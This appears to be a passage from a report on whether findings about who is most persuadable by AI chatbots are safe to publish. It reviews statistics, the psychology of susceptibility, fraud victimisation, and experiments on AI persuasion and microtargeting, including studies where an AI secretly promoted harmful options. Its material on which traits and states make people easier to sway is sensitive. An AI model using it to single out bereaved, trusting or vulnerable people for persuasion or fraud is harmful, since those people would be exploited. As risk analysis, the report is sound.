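Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose the chatbot company tests 50 traits that are unrelated to each other or to persuadability. On average, 2.5 of them will pass this test, and the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. If a paper reports only a trait that passed, readers can't tell from it whether the effect is real.

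The crudest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 traits would have to reach 0.1% instead of 5%. A less strict one controls the false discovery rate, the share of accepted results that are false. Lin and colleagues report this as a q-value next to each ordinary p-value. For example, Carney supporters who were already 100% certain to vote said they were slightly less certain after talking to the pro-Carney AI. The p-value was 0.023, which meets the usual 5% threshold, but the q-value was 0.121. If the researchers accepted every result at least that strong, they should expect about 12% of them to be false. The limit of the scale could also explain the drop, because people who start at 100% can't go up, so any random change in their answers is a decrease.

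The researchers added the q-values after an argument with a referee, who complained in the *Peer Review File* that the paper reported more than 40 outcome models without correction and treated the causal forests as confirmation. The researchers had argued that their main tests needed no correction because they had registered a small number of outcomes in advance. That is a fair defence of the main result, but not of a search through 19 traits for whatever matters most. The published supplement labels the forests "exploratory post hoc".

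AI makes it harder to count how many tests were run. Dell and Rambachan point out that a researcher who uses a language model to turn text into data can vary the model, the prompt and the definition of the thing measured with little effort. If the chatbot company scored each of its 50 traits in 20 different ways, it would run 1,000 tests, and about 50 would pass by luck. But an automated system can log every test it runs, which human researchers rarely do, and an editor can ask for that log.

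### How much people differ

Selective publication can mislead a whole field in the same way. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, avoided this problem by repeatedly running essentially the same experiment during the 2016 American presidential campaign and reporting every result. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 people either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, in 59 experiments on 49 advertisements.

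On average, an advertisement moved people's view of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across experiments was 0.07 points. Democrats moved 0.035 points more than Republicans, and independents 0.023 points more, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The researchers note that if a journal had published only the significant results, readers would have seen four striking effects, one in early May and three in October, and theorists could have invented reasons for them.

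They conclude that advertisements work about equally well on everyone and that campaigns should think hard before paying for expensive targeting. But when they divided each audience by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state, the effects on candidates' favourability varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), with an estimated standard deviation of 0.15. They note that this is small on a five-point scale, but it is three times the average effect. The variation is between combinations of advertisement and audience, so it does not show that one group is easier to persuade in general.

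The published paper gave the corresponding p-value for vote choice as 0.96, which the *Errata* correct to 0.0961. The result is still not statistically significant, so the researchers' conclusion stands, but the corrected figure is much weaker support for the idea that everyone responds alike.

The study also couldn't have detected a difference as small as the one in the invented example. The standard error on the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.035 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, which is larger than the invented gap of 0.78 points between trusting users and everyone else. To keep the surveys short, Coppock and colleagues didn't measure personality, interest in politics or enjoyment of thinking, so we can learn little from their results about the traits that a chatbot company would probably test.

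A small average effect can also hide larger effects in particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but affected some subgroups differently. Such results deserve both attention and suspicion, because researchers who find no average effect have an incentive to keep dividing the sample until they find one in some subgroup.

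### The size of study needed

The invented company needs to compare four averages: opinion with and without the persuasive conversation, among the most trusting tenth and among everyone else. Its finding is the difference between two differences, and each average adds its own noise. If half of each group gets the conversation, the number of people required is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 4\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

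Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinions, $p$ is the share of people in the trusting group and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. With $\sigma = 20$, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.78$, the required sample is about 230,000 people.

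Showing that the conversation works on average takes far fewer participants, about 3,100 with equal groups and an average effect of 2.0 points. A company that ran a study of that size and then tested whether the effect differed for the trusting tenth would have only a 6% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the measured gap would have to be at least 4.7 points, six times the true gap, and nearly one in five significant results would point the wrong way. An editor who receives a ranking of small differences between traits from a few thousand participants should therefore expect the differences to be exaggerated, if not in the wrong direction.

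Bigger effects need much smaller studies, because the number of people required falls with the square of the difference. If every effect in the example were five times as large, the average would be 10 points, as in the Canadian experiment, and a study would need only about 9,200 people.

Recording each person's opinion beforehand also reduces the sample needed, because it removes much of the noise. In the Canadian experiment, a model based mainly on earlier preferences explained about 80% of the variation in final ones. If the same were true for the company, it would need about 46,000 people instead of 230,000. A researcher who also recruited equal numbers from the most trusting tenth and from everyone else would need about 17,000, but finding the roughly 8,300 most trusting people would mean asking at least 83,000 people about their trust.

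That shortcut works only for someone who already knows which trait to test. A company that searched 50 traits, using the stricter threshold of 0.1%, would need about 500,000 people with the original design. Publishing even just the fact that trust matters would spare others most of that search.

Outsiders can sometimes run studies this large when someone else records the outcome for free. The Michigan mailing experiment could cover 229,461 voters, almost exactly the number required here, because public records showed who had voted. An outsider studying a chatbot would have to recruit and question every participant.

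Few organisations other than large platforms could establish that small differences in how people respond to chatbots are real. A company with tens of millions of users could change its chatbot's behaviour for a few hundred thousand of them, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Hardly anyone outside the company could repeat the experiment. An editor's best available check on the paper might be to have the company rerun the analysis, with an independent observer, on users whose data it had locked away at the start.

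## Comparing the finding with the psychology of susceptibility

Once an editor or ethics board has good reason to believe a finding about who is most persuadable, it should ask how much of the finding was already known. Psychologists have studied who is easily persuaded since the 1950s, and a finding already in textbooks gives a swindler little help. The editor or board should also ask whether the finding holds across topics, messages and outcomes, because a pattern that appears only when chatbots discuss elections is of little use to a swindler.

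### The search for a persuadable type

The most hazardous discovery would be a general trait of persuadability, because fraudsters, advertisers and campaigns could then all use the same list of names. Janis and Field looked for such a trait in a study published in *Personality and Persuasibility* (1959). They gave high-school students persuasive messages on several unrelated topics and checked whether the students who changed their minds about one topic also changed their minds about the others. They found a weak tendency to do so.

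Questionnaires haven't predicted who will be persuaded much better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In three experiments, participants also filled in the StP-II, a questionnaire designed to measure general susceptibility to persuasion. Their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the adviser had changed their answers. Expertise in the subject gave no protection.

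### Receiving and accepting a message

In 1968, the social psychologist William McGuire offered an explanation of why personality predicts persuasion so poorly. A message has to pass two steps to change someone's mind. The person must receive it, which means paying attention and understanding it, and must then accept it:

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{acceptance})$$

The second probability applies only to people who have received the message. Many traits affect the two steps in opposite ways. Intelligent people, for instance, follow a complicated argument more easily but are also more likely to spot its flaws. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect on three groups.

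| Message | Low intelligence | Middle | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated argument with flaws | 20% × 80% = 16% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| Simple slogan | 90% × 80% = 72% | 95% × 50% = 48% | 100% × 20% = 20% |
| Complicated argument without flaws | 20% × 90% = 18% | 50% × 80% = 40% | 80% × 70% = 56% |

The flawed argument works best on people of moderate intelligence, who understand enough of it to be moved but not enough to reject it. The slogan works best on the least intelligent group, and the sound argument works best on the most intelligent. So which group is most persuadable can depend on the message.

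A researcher who fitted a straight line to the first row would find no relationship, because the two ends are equal. A causal forest could find the peak in the middle, because it can split people by a trait more than once. Automated searches may therefore find patterns that older studies missed because nobody looked for a curve.

Rhodes and Wood tested McGuire's model in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), a meta-analysis of earlier studies. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, as the model predicts. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, with no peak in the middle. The intelligence result fits the second row of the table, and would make sense if most of the messages were easy to understand.

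A chatbot might change these patterns because it can explain a point again in simpler words, which should make the most difference to people who would otherwise have missed it. If so, the peak would move towards the lower end of the trait. One recent experiment is consistent with this, but only weakly. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with help from an AI agent that was either neutral or secretly promoting a harmful option. In financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option (p = 0.03). But the researchers examined several traits, so a single result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

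### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys thinking hard rather than avoiding it. Whether people who score highly are harder to persuade depends on what they are given to think about.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, explains why the effect of need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) can depend on the arguments used. People who are willing and able to think about a message judge it by its arguments, while others rely more on cues such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments. Suppose that people with a high need for cognition move 8 points after strong arguments and 0 after weak ones, while everyone else moves 4 points after either. Researchers who tested only strong arguments would conclude that need for cognition makes people more persuadable, and those who tested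 only weak ones would conclude that it makes them less so. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found this kind of pattern in 1983, when the quality of the arguments made more difference to students with a high need for cognition.

The AI studies' results on this trait conflict in the same way. In Talk2AI, the Italian study, people with a higher need for cognition reported more opinion change, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they were the best at resisting. Argument quality could explain the difference, since the advisers in the Jones experiments often had to defend a false answer. But people who like to reflect on their opinions may also notice or report more change, so the resistance result deserves more weight because it comes from measured answers rather than self-reports.

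The claim that "thoughtful people are harder to persuade" is both familiar and unreliable, which matters when deciding whether to publish it. A fraudster with a weak pitch who relied on it would avoid thoughtful people, but one with good forged evidence might miss some very good targets by doing the same.

### Persuasion profiles

People may also differ in what persuades them. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised a list of influence strategies, including appeals to authority (experts recommend this), consensus (most people choose this) and scarcity (only three left). Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, measured how the same people responded to such strategies over repeated trials. The differences between people were large compared with the average effects, and a strategy that increased compliance on average reduced it for some people.

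Suppose an appeal to authority moves Ann by 6 points and Ben by −2, while an appeal to consensus moves Ann by −2 and Ben by 6. Each strategy then moves the pair by 2 points on average, and neither person is more persuadable overall. Someone who knew which strategy suited each person could move both by 6. Kaptein and Eckles call a record of which strategies work on a person a persuasion profile. It is mainly useful for tailoring appeals, so it wouldn't help a fraudster decide whom to call first.

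Repeated trials also bring a researcher closer to measuring an individual's persuadability, which can't be measured with a single message. A shop can show Ann fifty products, half of them with an expert's recommendation, and compare what she buys with and without it. This works if seeing one product has little effect on how she responds to the next. That assumption is reasonable for socks but not for political beliefs, because a message that persuades her can't be undone before the next trial.

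In an earlier paper, *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (2010), Kaptein and Eckles raised the possibility that profiles built for one purpose could be used for another. A profile learned from book sales might help to sell insurance or collect donations. It is less clear how far profiles carry over. *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* points out that susceptibility is hard to measure when strategies share components. An expert's recommendation, for example, may persuade Ann because she respects experts or because she likes this one, and only the first reason would carry over to other experts.

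### Belief in misinformation

Research on misinformation offers larger samples but asks a slightly different question. In a typical study, people read news headlines and judge whether each is true. Someone may fall for a false headline because they are bad at telling true from false, or because they are inclined to call everything true. The second tendency is closer to what people usually mean by gullibility. Someone with the opposite tendency, to call everything false, is hard to swindle but is also likely to dismiss accurate warnings.

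*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) separated these two tendencies in a meta-analysis of 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements. Participants were right 68% of the time.

| Characteristic | Telling true from false | General tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | Better | More often "false" |
| More analytical thinking | Better | More often "false" |
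| More education | No clear difference | Slightly more often "true" |
| Republican rather than Democrat | Worse | Slightly more often "true" |
| Female rather than male | No clear difference | Slightly more often "false" |

Analytical thinking, measured by a short test with tempting wrong answers, had the strongest link with accuracy. The results for age and education contradict common stereotypes. But older people who join online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, so the age result may not apply to everyone.

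People were also much more likely to call a headline true if it looked familiar or suited their politics. Familiarity and political fit depend on the message as well as the person, and a persuader can create familiarity by repetition. The source also matters. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes research in which conservatives found misinformation from conservative sources more accurate than liberals did, while liberals trusted liberal sources more. A list of people who believed misinformation from one source could therefore fail to identify who would believe it from another.

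In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality patterns carry over from one subject to another. They measured 15 traits and asked people to judge claims about politics in one study and COVID-19 vaccines in the other. Four traits predicted belief in false claims in both studies. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking or on cognitive reflection, which Sultan and colleagues measured with the same kind of test, believed fewer false claims. People who had a conspiratorial outlook or found meaningless sentences profound believed more of them. A further analysis suggested that the four traits largely reflect a single underlying one.

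The other 11 traits, including self-esteem and all of the Big Five personality traits, showed no reliable link. Agreeableness predicted belief in political misinformation but not vaccine misinformation. That is a reason for caution about Talk2AI's finding that agreeable and extraverted people reported more opinion change. None of the 15 traits reliably predicted the general tendency to call things true, which is where a gullible personality should have shown up most clearly.

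Even the four successful traits have limits as a targeting tool. Conspiratorial outlook had the strongest correlation in the vaccine study, at 0.39, which means it accounts for about 15% of the variation in belief in false claims. These studies also measured belief rather than persuadability, since they didn't compare people who had seen a claim with people who hadn't.

### Fraud victims

Victims differ by type of fraud. In Pak and Shadel's survey, the *AARP Foundation National Fraud Victim Study* (2011), victims of investment fraud were more likely than the general public to be men, married, well educated and well paid. Victims of lottery fraud tended to be older and to have less education and lower incomes. In the Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), investment fraud victims did better than non-victims on questions about finance.

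These profiles don't show who is most persuadable, because people become victims only if a fraudster approaches them. Suppose wealthy men receive ten fraudulent calls a year and fall for 1% of them, while poor widows receive two and fall for 3%. About 10% of the men will become victims in a year, compared with 6% of the widows, even though the widows are three times as likely to fall for any one call. Investment swindlers look for people with money to invest, so a survey of their victims partly reflects whom the swindlers choose to call. It also leaves out victims who are too ashamed to tell anyone.

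The 2006 study also drew on undercover recordings of fraudsters' sales calls. The callers asked personal questions and fitted the pitch to the answers. Experienced con artists already do some of what a scoring model would do, so a finding is less novel if it describes what a skilled caller can hear in a few minutes.

### Lasting traits and passing states

Someone who is usually careful may be easy to deceive in the month after a funeral. Bereavement, loneliness and debt are states that come and go, whereas intelligence and need for cognition are traits that change slowly. The fraud victims in the 2006 study reported more trouble from negative life events than non-victims did. It is hard to know whether the events or the fraud came first, because losing one's savings causes debt and can end a marriage.

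An experiment can test whether the emotion comes first. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (2018), used a laboratory task to make people excited, angry or calm, then showed them misleading advertisements. Participants who became excited or angry as intended were more willing to buy the products than the calm ones. The result is less secure than it looks because the comparison left out people whose emotions didn't respond to the task, and they may have differed from the others to begin with. The study also covered only a few minutes of emotion, not months of grief.

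Direct evidence about serious states is scarce, partly for ethical reasons. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing. This was the right decision, but it removed some of the people most at risk. Unemployed participants seemed more likely than full-time workers to make harmful financial choices, but the result wasn't significant (p = 0.08). Different traits stood out in emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, where the clearest result was that people with a stronger sense of obligation chose better.

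Being unsure is a much more common state. Jones and colleagues found that people switched answers more often on questions where they had been less confident, but unsure people also switch more often without any persuasion. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence. Participants switched to the adviser's answer 79% of the time, and the researchers estimate that 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, participants had answered the question correctly and with great confidence. They switched to the AI adviser's answer 42% of the time, against a chance rate of about 3%. The adviser therefore added about 39 percentage points in both cases. The comparison is rough, because the experiments differed in other ways and the chance rates are calculated rather than observed, but it gives no sign that unsure people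 were more persuadable once chance switching is subtracted.

A list of persuadable people goes out of date faster if it is based on a temporary state than if it is based on a stable trait. Suppose persuadability scores follow a bell curve, and scores taken a year apart have a correlation of 0.5. Only about a third of today's top tenth would still be in the top tenth next year. A fraudster with an old list would be calling many people who have recovered, while a chatbot company could see from this week's conversations who has just lost a husband or a job. Compared with a paper about a stable trait, a paper about bereavement is therefore less useful to outsiders and more useful to anyone who continually receives new interaction data.

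### Persuasion by AI

Trust in AI is the best-supported predictor so far, though the evidence is mixed. It ranked first in the Canadian election experiment but made no detectable difference in the eight-week field test. Sabour and colleagues found a link between trust and harmful financial choices, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied people's reasons to trust an AI adviser. Jones and colleagues randomly gave participants an adviser that was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and revealed the correct answer after each. In the fifth conversation, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded 95% of people, compared with 80% for the mixed one and 61% for the one that was always wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment without revealing the answers, a good record no longer made the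 adviser more persuasive. In another experiment, a better record made an AI adviser much more persuasive (90% against 55%) but had little effect for human advisers (51% against 45%).

A chatbot company can therefore increase trust by giving good advice that users can check. Its most trusting users may score high more because they have had months of satisfactory answers than because they are trusting by nature, and a stranger on the telephone might find them no easier to persuade than anyone else. The finding would then be much less useful to an outside fraudster, unless he could pose as the chatbot.

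People can also yield to an AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

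If that explanation is right, the people a chatbot persuades most easily may include some who distrust it but don't bother to argue with it. Tomaino's account includes no test of this, and other evidence on the effect of the AI label is thin. Most of the participants whom Jones and colleagues paired with an AI correctly guessed that it was one. The nine who took it for a person gave way slightly more often than the rest, the opposite of Tomaino's pattern, but nine people are too few to be strong evidence against it.

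A Chinese study gives mixed evidence on whether familiarity with AI protects people from being persuaded by it. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot. On average, attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. They rose less among people with more experience of AI or more trust in science. Knowledge about AI made no clear difference overall, but among people who began with a negative view of the food's risks, those who knew more about AI shifted more.

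A simpler explanation for this odd mixture is that people who started with less favourable attitudes had more room to move up. People with more AI experience or more trust in science started out more favourable and rose less. Among those with a negative view of the risks, people who knew more about AI started out less favourable and rose more. Xi and colleagues suggest limited room as one explanation for the result on trust in science. Random error in the first answers would add to the pattern, because people who happen to mark themselves too low will tend to give a higher answer the second time, whatever happens in between. As in Talk2AI, everyone talked to the chatbot, so nobody can say how much of the difference would have appeared anyway. The claim that experienced users are harder to persuade is a hypothesis until someone repeats the study with a control group.

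### Familiar and surprising findings

Across several settings, people who think analytically have been better at rejecting false claims, and people have been easier to persuade when they have reason to trust the source. Self-esteem, need for cognition, age and education can make people more or less persuadable, depending on the message and the outcome. The statement that trusting users are easier for a chatbot to persuade would add almost nothing to this on its own. The invented company also measured a difference of 0.8 points among its own users. That figure is new, but nobody could assume that it applies to another company's chatbot or to a request for money.

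A surprising result would be more hazardous. If people who distrust chatbots but never argue back turned out to be the easiest to persuade, for example, few people would have thought to look for them. A surprising result is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of unsurprising hypotheses are true but only a tenth of surprising ones are, and that studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report one 5% of the time when there is none. Then about 94% of positive results for unsurprising hypotheses will be real, but only 64% of those for surprising ones. An editor who receives a surprising finding should ask for a second test, preferably with a different topic and a different chatbot. If the pattern survives, the editor will know that it is probably true and useful in more than one setting, and should handle it more carefully than before.

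## Measuring what personal targeting adds to persuasion

A true finding about who is most persuadable is dangerous only if it makes persuasion noticeably more effective. Most experiments on microtargeting tested tailoring, and they often found that it adds little. A persuadability finding mainly helps with targeting, and few experiments measured the gain from that.

### Facebook Likes and Cambridge Analytica

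In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel trained statistical models to predict people's traits from their Facebook Likes. They used data from about 58,000 volunteers, many of whom had also taken personality tests. Given one Democrat and one Republican, a model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Estimates of openness to experience, one of the Big Five personality traits, were nearly as accurate as a standard test. So Likes offered persuaders an easy way to learn people's personalities, though the researchers didn't try to persuade anyone.

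Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became famous for trying to put this idea into practice. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly friends of people who had taken a personality quiz, and worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In an October 2020 letter to Parliament, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that the company had mainly used well-known methods and widely available technology, that it had probably exaggerated how much data it held, and that some of its staff doubted its predictions. The regulator was investigating the misuse of personal data and didn't test whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, so we can learn little from the affair about how well microtargeting works.

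Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people for *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected people who had Liked pages that, for example, introverts tend to Like. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. The campaigns tested the effect of tailoring, because the researchers compared different advertisements aimed at the same kind of audience.

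Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018) that Matz and colleagues hadn't assigned the advertisements to people at random. The advertisements ran on Facebook, whose software shows each one to the members of an audience who seem most likely to respond to it. The introverts who saw the quiet advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the lively one, for example in age or in how often they shopped online. If so, part of the apparent gain from tailoring came from Facebook's own targeting. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but only random assignment could have ruled it out.

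### Choosing what to compare

Tailoring can look powerful or useless depending on the alternative. Write $\tau_m(x)$ for the average change that message $m$ causes among people of kind $x$. The gain from tailoring is then

$$G = E\left[\max_m \tau_m(X)\right] - \max_m E\left[\tau_m(X)\right]$$

The gain from personal targeting is the average effect of sending each kind of person the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of sending everyone the one message that works best overall. The invented figures below are for an electorate split evenly between two parties.

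| | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 4 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| Advertisement B | 0 points | 3 points | 1.5 points |

Sending advertisement A to Democrats and advertisement B to Republicans moves people by 3.5 points on average, 1.5 points more than sending everyone A. A researcher who compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones would report a gain of 3.5 points, because the mismatched ones move nobody. But a campaign that decides against tailoring would send everyone its best advertisement, so 1.5 is the more useful figure.

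Now suppose A moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 1, while B moves Democrats by 3 and Republicans by 0.5. A is the better choice for everyone, so $G$ is zero and an experiment on tailoring would find no benefit. Targeting can still add a lot, because A moves Democrats four times as much as Republicans, and a campaign that could afford to reach only half the electorate would do much better to choose Democrats.

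### Tailored political messages

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared tailored messages with the best single message. According to MIT News, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 Americans either a video advertisement or basic information about one of two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. A machine-learning model used the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had worked best overall, a random one or none.

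Tailored advertisements were up to 70% more effective than the best single advertisement. Tailoring to one attribute, such as party, worked as well as tailoring to several. The gain depended on the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla note that even random messages moved opinion on a basic income, but opinion on immigration clearly shifted only when the messages were tailored. In another experiment, on a less common kind of campaign, Tappin and colleagues found even smaller benefits from tailoring.

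Commercial persuaders and fraudsters may gain more than these figures suggest, because they can see who pays. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its choices, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 could tailor messages by itself. It received the demographic and political details of some of the 8,587 participants and wrote each of them a message on the spot. The tailored messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 points, and general ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226), but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Tailoring did change the messages in ways that mattered to readers. According to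 the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the paper, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person were about half as effective as the best general message.

The two experiments may differ because Tappin's model was trained on thousands of measured responses, while GPT-4 had to infer without such data what would appeal to, for example, a 50-year-old Republican teacher. An automated search of a chatbot's records would supply the kind of measurements GPT-4 lacked. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts warn against concluding that AI can't make personalised persuasion work. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

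Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personalities. They convert this effect into about 2,490 more people persuaded for every 100,000 who see an advertisement. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy instead of ratings. Someone can admire an advertisement without changing their mind, so the converted figure depends on how closely ratings track real persuasion.

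In other experiments on policy opinions, a tailored message did no better than a general one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. Each approach they tested moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average. The experiments could reliably detect gains of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

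In Britain, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) built climate messages for each person from parts a model expected them to like, such as a promise of jobs or a tax incentive (*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*). A single broad message built from the most popular parts raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%, and did clearly better than the tailored messages. Messages that people were predicted to dislike lowered support by more than well-matched messages raised it. If that holds elsewhere, tailoring is more useful for turning people against a policy than for promoting it.

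### Personal details in conversation

Conversations with AI persuade people more than most written messages do, so even a modest percentage gain from using personal data in them could matter. The biggest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In other versions, they also used nine demographic and political details to train the model or select its replies. This let them compare the benefit of personal data with that of other changes.

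| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message by it | 3.60 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training the model | 1.59 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |

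Personal data added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5 points, making the models about 5% more persuasive. No method of using the data added more than one point. The gains in the table come from different models and experiments, but personal data was clearly among the least effective ways to increase persuasion. Part of the reason may be that any chatbot already adapts to what the user says. The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to that adaptation.

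The effects also lasted in part. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a more alarming number in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They then estimated the odds that people would agree more with their opponent, compared with a debate against a human without those facts.

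| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% |

The 81.2% combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no facts to six. The gain from the facts alone is about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The original paper reported this gain as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. Salvi and colleagues corrected the P value to 0.07 in their *Author Correction* (2026), citing a calculation error. The plausible range runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so the facts may have helped a great deal or not at all.

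Readers sometimes mistake the 81.2% figure for the gain from personalisation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe the comparison correctly in their literature review, but treat the figure as the effect of personalisation when deciding how many people to recruit. They used it to calculate an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations and a required sample of 731. Putting 49% into the same formula gives 0.22 standard deviations and a required sample more than twice as large. They recruited 835 people and found that tailored texts by GPT-4 on ten political issues changed opinions no more than a neutral text. They didn't test untailored texts by GPT-4, so they couldn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

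### Donations and advertisements

Experiments in which people can give away money come closer to measuring what a fraudster wants. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were aimed at someone of the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some at a very different person, and some at a general audience.

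In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than general ones. In the second, with 642, a tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a general one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The researchers reused the same AI posts in the second experiment and changed only the human writers, so better AI writing can't explain why the results differed. In both experiments, people found posts that GPT-4.5 had tailored to the wrong kind of reader less persuasive than its general posts, which means that tailoring based on a poor guess about someone can be less persuasive than not tailoring at all.

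Differences between readers may have mattered more than differences between posts. People who were more religious gave more, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.17 in the two experiments, while the gain from tailoring in the second experiment was equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.06. A charity might therefore raise more by choosing its audience than by rewriting its appeal. But everyone in these experiments saw an appeal, so religious people may have been more willing to give even without one.

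Other results sound stronger than they are because of what the researchers compared. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), people who were one standard deviation more liberal were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician whose messages ChatGPT had written to appeal to liberals rather than conservatives. This compares matched messages with mismatched ones, which tends to overstate the benefit of tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people judged advertisements aimed at particular personalities and chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time and the human version 48.9%. This shows that AI can imitate human tailoring cheaply, but it doesn't show whether the tailoring increases sales.

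### Selected audiences

A direct test of targeting would score people for persuadability in advance, then give the same message to a random half of the high scorers and a random half of the low scorers. If the message had a larger effect on the high scorers, targeting them would have some value. Künzel and colleagues based their advice about Michigan's turnout letters on a reanalysis of an old experiment, not on a new test of this kind.

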